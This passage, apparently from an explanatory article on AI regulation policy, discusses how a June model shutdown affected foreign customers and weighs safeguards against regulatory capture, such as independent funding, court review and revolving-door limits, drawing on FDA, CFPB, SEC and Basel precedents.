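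The June shutdown showed that restrictions can also put off foreign customers. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, responded that "it is never a good idea to have one option". The research firm Gartner warned its clients about "unpredictable government interventions". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models, particularly open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. The EU was already trying to reduce its dependence on American technology before the shutdown.

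The shutdown also undercut a federal programme that promotes exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said the shutdown showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. A consultant quoted in the same article thought the shutdown might be a one-off.

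These are only predictions of lost sales, and Leicht doubted that any other country had enough chips and data centres to worry the administration. The complaints were also mostly about surprise. A foreign bank can't plan for an order that removes a model on a Friday evening, as it could for a 30-day test that applies to every new model.

### Protecting the regulator

Congress could add safeguards against both capture and displacement to any of the current bills, but each has a drawback.

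| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Independent funding | Companies or politicians using the budget as a threat | The agency's own leaders can still refuse to act |
| Published reasons | Secret favours and punishments | Some evidence would help attackers |
| Court review | Arbitrary decisions | Judges are slow and may know little about AI |
| Limits on staff moving to industry | Officials pleasing a future employer | Experts may refuse the job |
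| Expiry dates | Outdated rules that nobody repeals | Lobbyists get a regular chance to weaken the law |
| International agreements | Companies moving to countries with weaker rules | Countries may cheat |

Who can withhold an agency's money matters more than where the money comes from. The FDA's dependence on industry fees gives the companies it reviews some leverage. Congress tried to avoid this kind of problem when it funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of annual budgets. But in 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request money for the next quarter, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half. If the law set a levy on AI developers in advance, a company at least couldn't pay less when it disliked a decision.

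Evidence is mixed on whether officials who leave for industry were lenient while in government. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skills. A complete ban on officials joining AI companies would make it very hard to recruit people who understand frontier models. A more practical rule would bar former officials, for a year or two, from working on their new employer's dealings with the agency.

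The value of court review depends heavily on when it happens. Under Anthropic's October draft, officials would have to win in court before blocking a model, so the model could stay on sale while the judge decided. Letting officials suspend the model first and justify the decision to a judge within days would protect the public better and still give the company some protection. In his November plan, Amodei asks for a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because risk assessment is poor. That is probably true, but officials who have to explain a judgement in public will find it harder to use it to punish a company.

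An expiry date helps whoever wants the law to lapse. The June draft in the House would have preempted state laws for three years, Roll Call reported, so states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing. If testing requirements expired after three years, developers would benefit from inaction instead. Congress has to renew the law on drug companies' fees every five years, and the industry negotiates the terms with the FDA each time. An expiry date would therefore be safer on preemption than on safety rules.

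Banking offers a precedent for international rules. In 1988 a committee of central banks and regulators meeting in Basel agreed on minimum capital for international banks, partly so that banks in lenient countries wouldn't have an advantage. The agreement had no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted its standards, though it didn't prevent the 2008 financial crisis. AI has no comparable agreement yet. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Hassabis has endorsed the idea. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it wouldn't stop a developer in either country from gaining an advantage by skipping a test.
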